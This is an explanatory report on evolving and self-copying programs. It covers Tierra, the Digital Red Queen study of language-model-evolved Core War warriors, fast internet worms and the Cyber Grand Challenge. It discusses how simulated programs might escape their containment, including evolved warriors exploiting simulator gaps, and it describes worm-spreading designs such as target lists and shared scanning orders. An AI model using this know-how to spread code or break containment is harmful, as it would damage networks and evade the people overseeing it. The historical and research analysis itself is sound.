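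Other runs ended differently. One finished with 2,859 of the 3,584 addresses holding the instruction that compares two values, and another with 1,323 ADD instructions and only 78 of a possible 220 processes still running. Rasmussen and colleagues did not claim that development was open-ended, since it always seemed to get stuck. They attributed this mainly to brittleness, meaning that once the memory had reached a stable state, hardly any random change led to a different one. Programs also had no protected space, so any two that met altered each other, and it was hard to tell where one ended and the next began.

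### How Tierra worked

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had studied rainforest vines, wanted to start with a program that already copied itself and see what it would become. According to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992), he first planned to let programs evolve in the machine code of a real personal computer. He would cut the computer off from other machines, put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port, and label it "containment facility".

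In October 1989 Ray visited Los Alamos, where Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that he invent an imaginary computer and simulate it on a real one. They also warned him that random changes to a program would produce nothing but junk. Ray (1993) recalled in *How I created life in a virtual universe* that only Rasmussen fully believed in the plan.

The imaginary computer was called Tierra, Spanish for "Earth". Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes a shared memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. Two features of the machine language made programs less brittle.

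Tierra's language had only 32 instructions, and none contained a number. A random change to one instruction always produced another of the 32. Redcode has ten basic instructions, but most include addresses, and by Ray's count there are about 10¹¹ different complete instructions.

Programs also referred to places in memory by pattern instead of by distance. Two of the instructions, which can be written 0 and 1, did nothing except form patterns called templates. If a jump instruction was followed by 0001, the simulator searched in both directions for the nearest 1110, the opposite pattern, and continued from there, so a jump could still work after the code around it had moved or changed length. If the simulator found no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, it ignored the jump and recorded an error.

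A program could write only to its own block of memory and to one block it had reserved for its offspring, but it could read and run the code of any other program.

Each program had its own simulated processor, and the simulator ran the programs in turn. Unlike in Core War, every new program got its own turns, so the descendants of a program that reproduced quickly got a growing share of the computer's time.

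When the soup was about 80 percent full, a function called the "reaper" began removing programs. It always removed the program at the top of a queue, which new programs joined at the bottom. A program generally moved up one place when it made an error, and down one place when it successfully executed either of two difficult instructions. Badly faulty programs were therefore removed early, and most others were removed as they got older. A removed program's code stayed in the soup until another program overwrote it.

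Random change came from three sources:

- The simulator flipped a random bit somewhere in the soup about once every 10,000 executed instructions.
- It flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. At that rate, between 3 and 8 percent of the offspring of an 80-instruction program contain a copying error.
- Instructions occasionally gave a slightly wrong result, such as adding 2 or 0 instead of 1.

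Ray did not choose which programs would survive. That depended on how well they reproduced under these rules.

### From the ancestor to the parasite

To test the simulator, Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor". Of these, 48 did nothing but form templates. The program reproduced in five steps:

1. It searched for the templates that marked its beginning, 1111, and its end, 1110.
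2. It subtracted one address from the other to work out its size.
3. It reserved a block of memory of that size.
4. It called its copying routine, which had the template 1100 and copied the program one instruction at a time.
5. It released the block as a new program with its own processor, and returned to step 3.

The first copy took 839 executed instructions, and each later copy took 813. After about 400,000 instructions, the soup held roughly 375 programs and the reaper began killing programs.

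Ray first ran Tierra on a laptop on the night of 3 January 1990. He expected to spend years improving the design before anything evolved, but a bar chart soon showed programs of 79 instructions overtaking the ancestor, and then a large population of programs with only 45. According to Levy, Ray had thought a program needed more than 60 instructions to copy itself.

One flipped bit is enough to produce the 45-instruction program. The flip changes the template of the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine.

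When the offspring calls the routine, the simulator finds no match inside the program and searches the memory around it. If an ancestor is close enough, the offspring's processor runs the ancestor's routine. The routine copies the offspring, because that is the block recorded in the processor.

Ray called such programs parasites. They did not harm their hosts directly, but they had less code to copy, so they reproduced faster and crowded the hosts out. When hosts became rare, most parasites could not find a copying routine within range. Their failed calls counted as errors and moved them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations kept rising and falling in turn.

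Later programs exploited or resisted one another in further ways:

| Instructions | Ray's term | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Parasite | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Immune host | Reproduced, but parasites of size 45 died out around it |
| 51 | Parasite | Survived alongside an immune host |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Made parasites copy it instead of themselves |
| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Reproduced only next to similar programs |
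| 27 | Cheater | Sat between social programs and took over their processors |

Ray checked several of these relationships in separate runs. When one 45-instruction parasite started between two immune hosts, it reproduced at first and then died out. When the ancestor replaced the immune hosts, the parasite and the ancestor both survived indefinitely. The successful 51-instruction parasite was the same as the 45-instruction one except that seven instructions of unknown origin replaced a single instruction. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction programs against the immune host, and all failed.

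According to Levy, hosts were immune because they kept no record of their own size and location, and a parasite that ran their code lost its own record too. An immune host had to measure itself again for every copy, which took time, but less than it had been losing to parasites. Later parasites could also measure themselves again.

The hyper-parasite differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite used the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the size and location stored there with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

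Parasites could also keep a population varied. Ray started a run with hosts of 20 different sizes and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, eight sizes were left. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite's. He also found that evolution could continue without mutation, because parasites sometimes mixed pieces of different programs in their offspring.

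Nobody had written a parasite, so the result supports Ray's claim that programs can evolve behaviour their author did not plan. But Ray had made parasitism possible by letting programs run each other's code and letting the search for templates continue past a program's own boundary. If programs could have run only their own code, the 45-instruction program would have been unable to reproduce.

### How far programs could shrink

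If every program gets the same amount of processor time, a shorter one has an advantage because it has less to copy. Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, reports eight runs with a later version of the machine language and an ancestor of 82 instructions. Within 400 generations, evolution had shortened the programs to as few as 23 instructions. In some runs the programs stopped shrinking at larger sizes, and running them longer changed little.

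| Program | Instructions | Processor cycles per copy | Cycles per instruction copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 82 | 688 | 8.39 |
| Largest final program | 43 | 143 | 3.33 |
| Fastest final program | 24 | 95 | 3.96 |
| One of the smallest | 23 | about 114 | 4.96 |

The larger programs had evolved loop unrolling, a technique that human programmers also use. On each pass through its loop, the ancestor copied one instruction, reduced a counter, checked whether the counter had reached zero and jumped back to the start. The 43-instruction program copied three instructions on each pass, so it checked and jumped a third as often.

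Ray took this as a sign that the larger programs were not simply evolutionary dead ends, since they copied each instruction in fewer cycles. But speed of reproduction depends on the cycles needed for the whole copy, and the 43-instruction program needed one and a half times as many as the 24-instruction one, so by that measure it was a dead end.

The smallest program to evolve in the original machine language had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*. When Ray changed the rules to favour large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

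### Can a program leave an imaginary computer?

Ray feared that evolution in real machine code could produce viruses or worms that kept changing and were therefore hard to eradicate. But Tierra's programs were "nothing more than data on a real computer", and Ray thought them no more dangerous than a text file. The simulator executed each instruction inside the soup. If someone copied a program to another machine, that machine's processor could not execute it.

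This is a good argument against accidental escape, and a stronger one than the metal bars, which would not have helped if someone had carried a disk to another computer. But Tierra's containment, like Core War's, depends on the simulator working correctly. *Digital Red Queen* used a language model to write Core War programs, and had to modify its simulator because some of these programs exploited gaps in it. For example, numbers could grow exponentially until they were astronomically large. Such numbers can use up the real computer's memory and processing time, so a program can interfere with the machine without leaving the simulation.

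The simulator's author also decides what its programs can reach. Ray later added instructions for using a network, which gave programs information about the processor time and memory available to Tierra on other machines. Programs were no longer confined to a single computer, but they could still run only where there was a copy of Tierra.

Finally, people can translate programs. Ray had written a self-copying program for a real computer before he rewrote it for Tierra, so programs can also be translated from Tierra to a real computer. An evolved parasite would be useless on a real computer without the templates and shared code it depended on. A general method for improving programs would be easier to transfer.

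Ray also mentioned that real machine languages might be too brittle to evolve much. If so, the danger he wanted to avoid was small from the start. Coreworld's results suggest the same brittleness, since random changes to Redcode soon destroyed MICE.

### Are computer viruses alive?

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, compared computer viruses with Farmer and Alletta Belin's list of nine properties of life and concluded that viruses are not alive. They do meet some of the criteria, since they store descriptions of themselves, respond to their surroundings and grow in number.

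Spafford thought the resemblance was superficial on other points. A virus has no metabolism, because it is the computer that uses the energy, and it would use the same energy to run a game. The computer also does the copying, much as a factory could build a photocopier from its blueprints without the blueprints reproducing themselves. And someone can take a virus apart and reassemble it in working order, which is not possible with an animal.

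Viruses also did not evolve. Programmers made their many variants. Polymorphic viruses, which encrypt or rearrange each new copy to avoid detection, changed their form without changing what they did. The virus DenZuk overwrote another virus, Brain, but only because its author had programmed it to. In one case, two strains of a Macintosh virus combined into new forms, most of which could not reproduce.

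Some of these arguments would also apply to Tierra's programs, which relied on a computer to copy them, and to biological viruses, which rely on a cell. Evolution is a better dividing line. Ray had used it too, writing that viruses, worms and Core War programs copied themselves but "fortunately" did not evolve. Spafford thought an evolving virus might have to be bigger than the operating system it infected. An 80-instruction program could evolve in Tierra because the simulator supplied the mutations and removed the less successful programs, but a virus on a real computer would not have this help.

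Ackley (2000) was less willing to rule viruses out. In 1999 the Melissa virus reached more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks and disrupted networks even though it carried no payload. A computer virus has real effects on the machines it infects, whereas a simulated forest fire burns nothing.

Spafford's practical advice does not depend on the definition. He compared experiments with computer viruses to experiments with smallpox or anthrax, and suggested doing them in a computing environment, such as Core War, so different from ordinary ones that a virus could not work outside it.

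### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen*, which researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI published in January 2026, evolved Core War programs again, but used a language model instead of random errors to change them. The name refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name to describe species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

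Each run starts with one warrior. In the first round, the algorithm evolves a second warrior to beat it. In the next round it evolves a third to fight both of the others, and so on. Earlier warriors stay as they are. A round works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a warrior at random from an archive.
2. The language model GPT-4.1 mini, which has a short Redcode manual in its instructions, edits the warrior to improve it.
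3. The simulator runs the new version against the earlier champions 20 times, from random starting positions.
4. The algorithm sorts it by how many processes it started and how much memory it used. Each combination has one place in the archive, which the new warrior takes if the place is empty or it scores higher than the current holder.

Sorting preserves different kinds of warrior, including weak ones that may lead to something better. Without it, the search produced worse results.

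The score rewards both surviving and eliminating others. In a battle between two warriors, two points are handed out evenly over time, and the warriors still alive at each moment share them equally. If one dies halfway through, it gets half a point and the other gets one and a half.

The researchers first tested how much a single round could achieve against 294 warriors written by people:

| Method | Result |
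|---|---|
| A warrior the model wrote in one attempt | Beat 1.7 percent on average |
| Best-of-eight sampling, all selected warriors together | Beat 22.1 percent |
| One warrior evolved against each opponent, all together | Beat 89.1 percent, and beat or drew with 96.3 percent |
| One of these evolved warriors alone | Beat or drew with 27.9 percent on average |

Nearly every human-written warrior therefore lost to at least one evolved warrior, but most evolved warriors did well only against the opponent they had evolved to beat.

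Digital Red Queen ran the full process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors they had not met. As the rounds went on, the champions became better all-round fighters, beating or drawing with a larger share of the human-written warriors on average. One evolved warrior beat 254 of the 317 and drew with 14 more. The most successful types started many processes while using little memory. This fits Core War's rules, because an opponent has to stop every process to win.

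Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in their results against the 317 opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. *Digital Red Queen* compares this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The effect was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. Some of it may reflect the rising scores, because warriors that beat most opponents necessarily have similar records. Two warriors can also have similar records while fighting in different ways.

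The researchers give safety reasons for using Core War. Criminals already use language models, and a closed arena lets researchers study a contest between attack and defence before similar contests develop on real systems. Like Ray, the researchers also argue that the programs cannot run outside their simulator. That argument applies to the warriors but not to the algorithm that makes them, which the paper suggests using to discover real exploits and defences.

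### Copying, selection and redesign

When people say that a new version of malware has "evolved", they can mean very different things. Morris's worm only copied itself. Polymorphic viruses belong in the same category, because their copies look different but behave the same, and a defence against that behaviour works on all of them.

Evolution by random variation and selection requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. Coreworld's programs underwent many random changes but seldom survived long enough to pass them on. Tierra met all three conditions. Its programs improved without anyone having to understand them, but this took a great many failures and a machine language that tolerated random changes.

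A virus writer who studies an antivirus program can deliberately redesign the virus to get past it. The writer can change many instructions at once and use knowledge of why the last version failed.

Digital Red Queen combines selection with something close to redesign. Its warriors don't have to copy themselves, because the algorithm stores and copies them. The language model has the rules and tries to improve the warriors, but it never receives the battle results. Because the warriors it wrote in a single attempt were so poor, most of the progress probably came from repeated editing and selection rather than from the model's understanding of the game. The researchers note that the model could be given the battle results. It could then work out why a warrior had lost before changing it, much as the language-model worms of 2026 use the result of one attack to choose the next.

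## Fast worms: a 2002 prediction, Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya

The worms that spread fastest on real networks did not evolve or adapt. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July 2001. Every copy picked internet addresses at random and tried the same exploit on whatever it found there. This behaviour was simple enough for an equation to describe the outbreak. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the equation to Code Red in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* and used it to work out how fast a better-designed worm could spread. They presented the paper in August 2002, and the first real worm of that speed, Slammer, appeared the following January.

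### Code Red and the growth equation

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye announced the flaw on 18 June 2001, Microsoft released a patch eight days later, and the worm appeared on 12 July.

The first version hardly spread because its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order (Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*, 2002). Each newly infected machine repeated attempts that earlier copies had already made. On 19 July a second version appeared that started from a different value on each machine, and infections began to grow exponentially. At the peak, CAIDA (2001), a research group that measures internet traffic, observed more than 2,000 new infections a minute.

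The model that Staniford and colleagues used has four quantities besides the time *t*, which they measured in hours:

- *N* is the number of vulnerable machines on the internet.
- *a* is the fraction of them that the worm has infected by time *t*.
- *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost none are infected yet.
- *T* is the time at which half the vulnerable machines are infected.

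At any moment there are *Na* infected machines. Each finds *K* vulnerable machines an hour, but a fraction *a* of these already have the worm, so only *K*(1 − *a*) are new. In a short time *dt*, the number of infected machines therefore rises by

N da = Na × K(1 − a) × dt

Dividing by *N* and *dt* gives the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in which everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else:

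da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Its solution is easiest to read as a ratio of infected to uninfected machines:

a/(1 − a) = e^(K(t − T))

For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues found that *K* was about 1.8. Since e^1.8 is about 6, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines rose sixfold every hour.

Suppose there are 360,000 vulnerable machines and the worm starts on 10 of them. The ratio is then 10 to 359,990, or about 1 to 36,000. Half the machines are infected when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, so it must grow by a factor of 36,000. That takes ln(36,000)/1.8 = 10.49/1.8, or about 5.8 hours.

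| Hours since the start | Infected machines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 370 |
| 4 | 13,000 |
| 5 | 66,000 |
| 5.8 | 180,000 |
| 8 | 353,000 |

The real outbreak was similar. The second version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC, and the halfway point was 16:00 in one published fit and just before 17:00 in the other.

While infections are rare, their number doubles every ln 2/*K* hours, or 23 minutes for Code Red. *K* depends on how fast the worm searches and how many machines are vulnerable. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses, so if *N* machines are vulnerable, an infected machine that tries *s* random addresses an hour finds about *sN*/2³² of them an hour. At 10 addresses a second, with 300,000 vulnerable machines, this gives a *K* of about 2.5. When Staniford and colleagues simulated such a worm, its spread fitted a *K* of 2.6.

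The model assumes that *K* is the same for every machine and that nobody repairs anything during the outbreak. Its limits became clear when Code Red broke out again on 1 August. The worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, but computers with wrong clocks had kept spreading it. *K* was only 0.7 in the new outbreak, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to less than 40 percent of the July figure. But Moore, Shannon and Brown counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, more than three-quarters of the July total. Patching had evidently helped, but probably less than the drop in *K* suggests.

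### A worm designed on paper

In the worked example, the worm takes nearly four of the 5.8 hours to reach its first 10,000 machines. Staniford and colleagues saw that an attacker could skip most of this stage by preparing a list of likely targets in advance. Each copy would pass half of its remaining list to the next machine it infected, so the worm would get through the whole list in seconds.

Random searching is also wasteful late in an outbreak, when most of the vulnerable machines a copy finds are already infected. The paper proposed that all copies follow the same shuffled order of addresses from different starting points. A copy that met an infected machine would jump to a new random point in the order, because another copy was already working through the addresses that followed. After meeting several infected machines without finding a new one to infect, it would stop searching.

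They tested both ideas in a simulator with 300,000 vulnerable machines. The equation gives the first three times below, assuming the first two worms each start on one machine and the list puts the third on 10,000 machines at once. The last figure comes from the simulation.

| Design | Time to infect 99.99 percent |
|---|---|
| 10 addresses a second | More than 8 hours |
| 100 addresses a second | About 50 minutes |
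| 100 a second, with a target list | About 30 minutes |
| 100 a second, with a target list and a shared order | About 15 minutes |

They called the last design a Warhol worm, after the saying that everyone will be famous for 15 minutes.

A worm with a list of nearly every server that ran the vulnerable software would not need to search for targets. If each copy infected ten machines and gave each of them a share of the list, the worm would reach 3 million servers in seven rounds, which the paper estimated would take less than thirty seconds. The paper calculated this figure without running a simulation, and it notes that the copies might slow each other down by congesting the network.

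A slow worm could be just as dangerous if nobody noticed it. The paper described one that never searched for victims and copied itself only when computers contacted each other for ordinary reasons, such as sharing music files. In November 2001, computers at one university exchanged files with about 9 million addresses through a single file-sharing system. A flaw in that software could have let an attacker take over millions of machines without creating any unusual pattern of connections.

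Staniford and colleagues wanted governments to set up a "Center for Disease Control" for worms. Experts still identified outbreaks by emailing each other, which took hours. The centre would analyse worms and run sensors across the internet, along with automatic systems to block outbreaks. The paper left open who would control these systems and who would pay if they blocked the wrong traffic.

### Slammer

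Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that it reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, whose 2002 prediction Slammer confirmed, all helped to analyse the worm.

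The 2002 paper predicted the speed correctly, but Slammer achieved it by a cruder method. It searched addresses at random, much faster than Code Red had. It had no target list and no shared search order, so there is no sign that its author had learned anything from the paper.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 4,000 bytes | 376 bytes |
| Addresses tried per second by one machine | About 11 | About 4,000 on average at first |
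| *K* | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | About 7 per minute |
| Infected machines | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 |

Code Red had to open a connection before it could send its exploit. It tried about a hundred addresses at a time, but most never answered, and each attempt had to wait for a reply or time out. Slammer was small enough to fit into a single packet, the unit in which the internet carries data, and the flaw it exploited allowed one packet to take over a machine. The worm could therefore send a complete copy of itself to every address it tried without waiting for a reply.

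Only the network connection limited Slammer's speed. Each packet, including addressing information, was 404 bytes, or 3,232 bits, so a connection of 100 million bits a second could carry about 31,000 copies a second. The fastest machine the researchers observed sent 26,000 a second.

Slammer's initial doubling time was about 6 seconds (ln 2/*K*, with *K* at 7 per minute). Moore and colleagues gave it as 8.5 seconds, a figure that most later accounts repeat, but that is 1/*K*, the average time one copy takes to infect one more machine. The total doubles sooner because new copies start spreading at once. Their doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red should likewise be about 26 minutes, given their *K* of 1.6 per hour. Both published times are too long by the same factor, so it is still true that Slammer spread more than 200 times as fast as Code Red.

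After about three minutes, the worm's total scanning rate levelled off at a little over 55 million addresses a second, because its copies were competing for the same connections and some networks had collapsed under the load. If 75,000 machines had each kept trying 4,000 addresses a second, the total would have been 300 million.

Slammer's random number generator was faulty too, and each copy could reach only part of the internet. But the copies started from different values, so together they covered nearly all of it. The first version of Code Red had failed because its copies all started from the same value.

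People did little to slow the spread. Within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's packets, which was easy because few important services needed the port the worm used. This relieved the networks, but almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast. They added that a worm that stopped sending packets after ten minutes might have left tens of thousands of infected machines that nobody could identify.

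Like the Morris worm, Slammer had no payload and did its damage by congesting networks. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. The same researchers reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that they had found almost no clues to the worm's author, who had copied much of the code from a published exploit. Nobody had found the first infected machine either.

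### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry and NotPetya, the two major worms of 2017, relied on exploits that the NSA had built for spying. The main one, EternalBlue, attacked an old file-sharing system in Windows. It needed no action by the user and gave the intruder the highest level of control over the machine. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites press accounts that NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit, and then used it for at least five years.

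A group called the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools. Early in 2017 the NSA told Microsoft about the flaws, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. WannaCry struck on 12 May, eight weeks after the patch was released, and NotPetya on 27 June, fifteen weeks after, but many users had still not installed the patch.

WannaCry, which the United States blames on North Korea, searched both the local network and random internet addresses for vulnerable machines. It infected some 230,000 of them in about seven hours. It encrypted each victim's files and demanded a ransom, but had no way to match payments to victims.

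Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a web address made of random-looking letters, and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found the address in the code and registered it for a small fee, which prevented most further damage. This failed on some networks where security software blocked the address, because the worm got no answer and went ahead. The Xerox researchers had also given their worm an emergency stop, which they used themselves, but WannaCry's could be triggered by an outsider. Nobody knows why it was included, though Hutchins has suggested that the worm escaped before it was finished.

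Without the switch, WannaCry could have spread much further, though it is hard to say how far. Infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. In a deliberately simple calculation, Halstead and Righetti extend that rate for another 13 hours, which turns 230,000 infections into 444 million, more than the roughly 400 million computers that were vulnerable before the patch. The logistic equation, with the same initial growth, gives about 205 million after 13 hours. Even that is too high, because it assumes that nobody had installed the patch and nobody would have disconnected a machine.

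NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine. The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 percent of Ukrainian companies used. From there the worm spread only within each organisation's own network. It used EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit on unpatched machines. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines, which let it into patched ones, so one unpatched machine could expose a whole company. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a disguise, because nobody could recover the files.

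These restrictions did not keep the worm in Ukraine, because company networks cross borders. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian office, and the worm spread from there through Maersk's network. It also hit companies in Russia. About a quarter of the infections were outside Ukraine, according to the security company ESET.

### How much damage the worms did

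Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. In their detailed discussion, they give ranges of $1–4 billion for WannaCry and $3–10 billion for NotPetya.

The NotPetya figure comes mainly from a 2023 study in which Crosignani and colleagues found $1.8 billion in losses at eight large companies and $7.3 billion among their customers. They left out Ukrainian companies, which makes the total too low, but they also counted sales that companies lost to rivals, which were not losses to the economy as a whole. Halstead and Righetti also scaled up a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the national loss and got only $2.6 billion.

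The WannaCry figure is less reliable. It is extrapolated from the cost to hospitals in England. One study put that cost at £6 million, while a government estimate for the health service was £92 million. The upper limit of $4 billion assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000.

Older figures are even less reliable. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the email worm SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the largest estimates came from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its method secret and gained publicity from high numbers. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. This is a reason to distrust the $2.6 billion figure that Moore, Shannon and Brown quoted for Code Red and its successors.

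### Why lone authors stopped releasing major worms

Halstead and Righetti sort 17 major worms by type of author, using a dataset that Tom Johansmeyer compiled for the years 1998 to 2023:

| Author | 1999–2004 | 2007–2008 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Sasser | | |
| Probably an individual | Klez, SirCam, SoBig, Slammer, MyDoom | | |
| Organised group | Yaha | Storm Worm, Conficker | |
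| State | | | WannaCry, NotPetya |
| Unknown | Code Red, Nimda, Swen, Mimail | | |

Only three of the thirteen early worms have a firmly identified lone author, and even "probably" is generous for Slammer because its author left so few traces. The dataset also includes only worms with a published damage estimate above $800 million, so inflated early estimates may have added worms that would not otherwise qualify. The decline is still probably real, because there is separate evidence that many of the early worms infected huge numbers of machines, including about 50 million for ILOVEYOU.

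Worms took little work to write in those years. Most of the early ones travelled by email and relied on people to open an attachment. One study estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks to write and Sasser two person-months. The people who wrote those two seem to have wanted to prove their skill, while SoBig and Mimail were probably written for commercial spamming. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a person-year of expert work.

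Microsoft made such worms harder to write, partly in response to the outbreaks. In 2003 it introduced email filtering and a regular schedule for patches. The next year it changed the default settings of Windows XP to encourage updates, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 percent. Patching reduces *N* in the growth equation, and therefore *K*, so a worm has fewer machines to infect and spreads more slowly. Anyone who wanted a worm to reach millions of computers now needed a flaw that few people had patched in software that nearly everyone used, and such flaws had become hard to find.

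The criminal group behind Conficker infected about 10 million machines in 2008 and 2009 but never used them for a major attack because it feared prosecution.

The April 2017 leak removed the expense for a while, because anyone could download EternalBlue. Yet the only major worms that followed came from states. Halstead and Righetti caution that lone authors had only about three months before patching closed the opportunity, which may have been too short to build the rest of a worm.

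## The Cyber Grand Challenge: automated systems that attack and defend

Stopping a worm as fast as Slammer would take software that finds and repairs flaws by itself. In 2014 the Pentagon agency DARPA started the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition to build such software. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the top three won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

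The final was a game of capture the flag, a contest in which hackers defend their own computers and break into everyone else's. No human could take part in this one. Each team's system ran on 64 servers with no connection to the outside world, while its developers watched from near the stage.

### A small operating system and a strict referee

The contest used DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for it. DECREE had only seven system calls, which programs use to request services such as sending data or obtaining more memory, while Linux has more than 300. An analysis tool needs a model of every call to predict what a program will do. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible. The team, from the University of California at Santa Barbara, finished third with its system, Mechanical Phish. DECREE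 was also a safety measure. DARPA (2014) described it as incompatible with any other software in the world.

During the day the organisers released 82 small network services, each with at least one planted flaw, and gave every system identical copies without source code. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest's data, lists 96 rounds in just over nine hours, or about one every six minutes. Most rounds had 15 services in play.

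A system could attack a rival only by sending an exploit to the organisers' software, which ran it in the next round. The exploit succeeded if it crashed the service in a precisely controlled way, which stood for taking over a machine, or if it extracted four bytes from a secret page of memory, which stood for stealing data.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. For every service in every round, a system received 100 points multiplied by three numbers:

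- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the service stopped working properly or used too much time or memory.
- **Security** was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round, and 1 otherwise.
- **Evaluation** was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system exploited through the same service.

| What happens to a working service in one round | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
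| Nobody exploits it, and the system attacks nobody | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 | 200 |
| A rival exploits it, and the system attacks nobody | 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 100 |
| Nobody exploits it, and the system exploits three rivals | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5 | 300 |
| Nobody exploits it, and the system exploits all six rivals | 100 × 1 × 2 × 2 | 400 |
| The system is installing a repair | 100 × 0 | 0 |

A repair took the service offline for one round, to reflect the expense of downtime on real networks. Every rival could also download the new version and look for flaws in it. A system that attacked nobody lost 200 points for the missed round and 100 for each successful attack against it. Even a perfect repair was therefore worth making only if it prevented more than two rounds of successful attacks.

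### How Mayhem found flaws and chose repairs

The winning system, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. ForAllSecure's chief executive, Brumley (2018), described in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* how Mayhem combined two ways of finding flaws.

Fuzzing runs a program many times on slightly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It is fast but gets stuck on exact checks. If a service continues only when it receives one particular four-byte number, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

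Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra. It follows the program's instructions and collects the conditions the input must meet for the program to take a certain path. A solver then calculates an input that meets them all. This gets past checks for an exact value, but a large program has too many paths to follow.

Defense One (2016) reported that Mayhem's fuzzer and symbolic execution engine shared interesting inputs through a database. Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67 percent of the bugs and symbolic execution for 33 percent. These figures understate symbolic execution's contribution, because it often produced an input that reached a promising part of the code, and the fuzzer found the bug from there.

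Mechanical Phish used a similar combination of techniques and found exploitable crashes in more than 40 services, but produced working exploits for only 15, partly because of errors in its own code.

Mayhem prepared two kinds of repair: general safety checks throughout a program, whether or not it had found a flaw there, and a specific check at the site of a known bug. It then replayed its test inputs on each version to check that the service still worked and to measure the extra time and memory it used. The scoring allowed 5 percent extra without a penalty. Above that, Brumley explained, keeping the flawed original could be better unless someone seemed to be attacking it. Mayhem repaired only 10 services during the final.

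### How a system that had stopped working won

Mayhem broke down around the middle of the contest and won anyway. These are the final scores, with Team Shellphish's counts of successful attacks:

| System | Points | Services it exploited | Services on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
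| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

*The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) calculates from the published data that an entry that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish did a similar calculation and got 255,678 points, also enough for third place. Both figures may be somewhat too high, since some exploits that failed against repaired services might have worked against unrepaired ones.

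Mayhem won because of the lead it had built by the end of round 49, when it was about 9,500 points ahead of Xandra. In the remaining rounds Mayhem earned 125,028 points, almost the same as the 125,300 that the do-nothing entry would have earned, but Xandra narrowed the gap by only 1,500 points.

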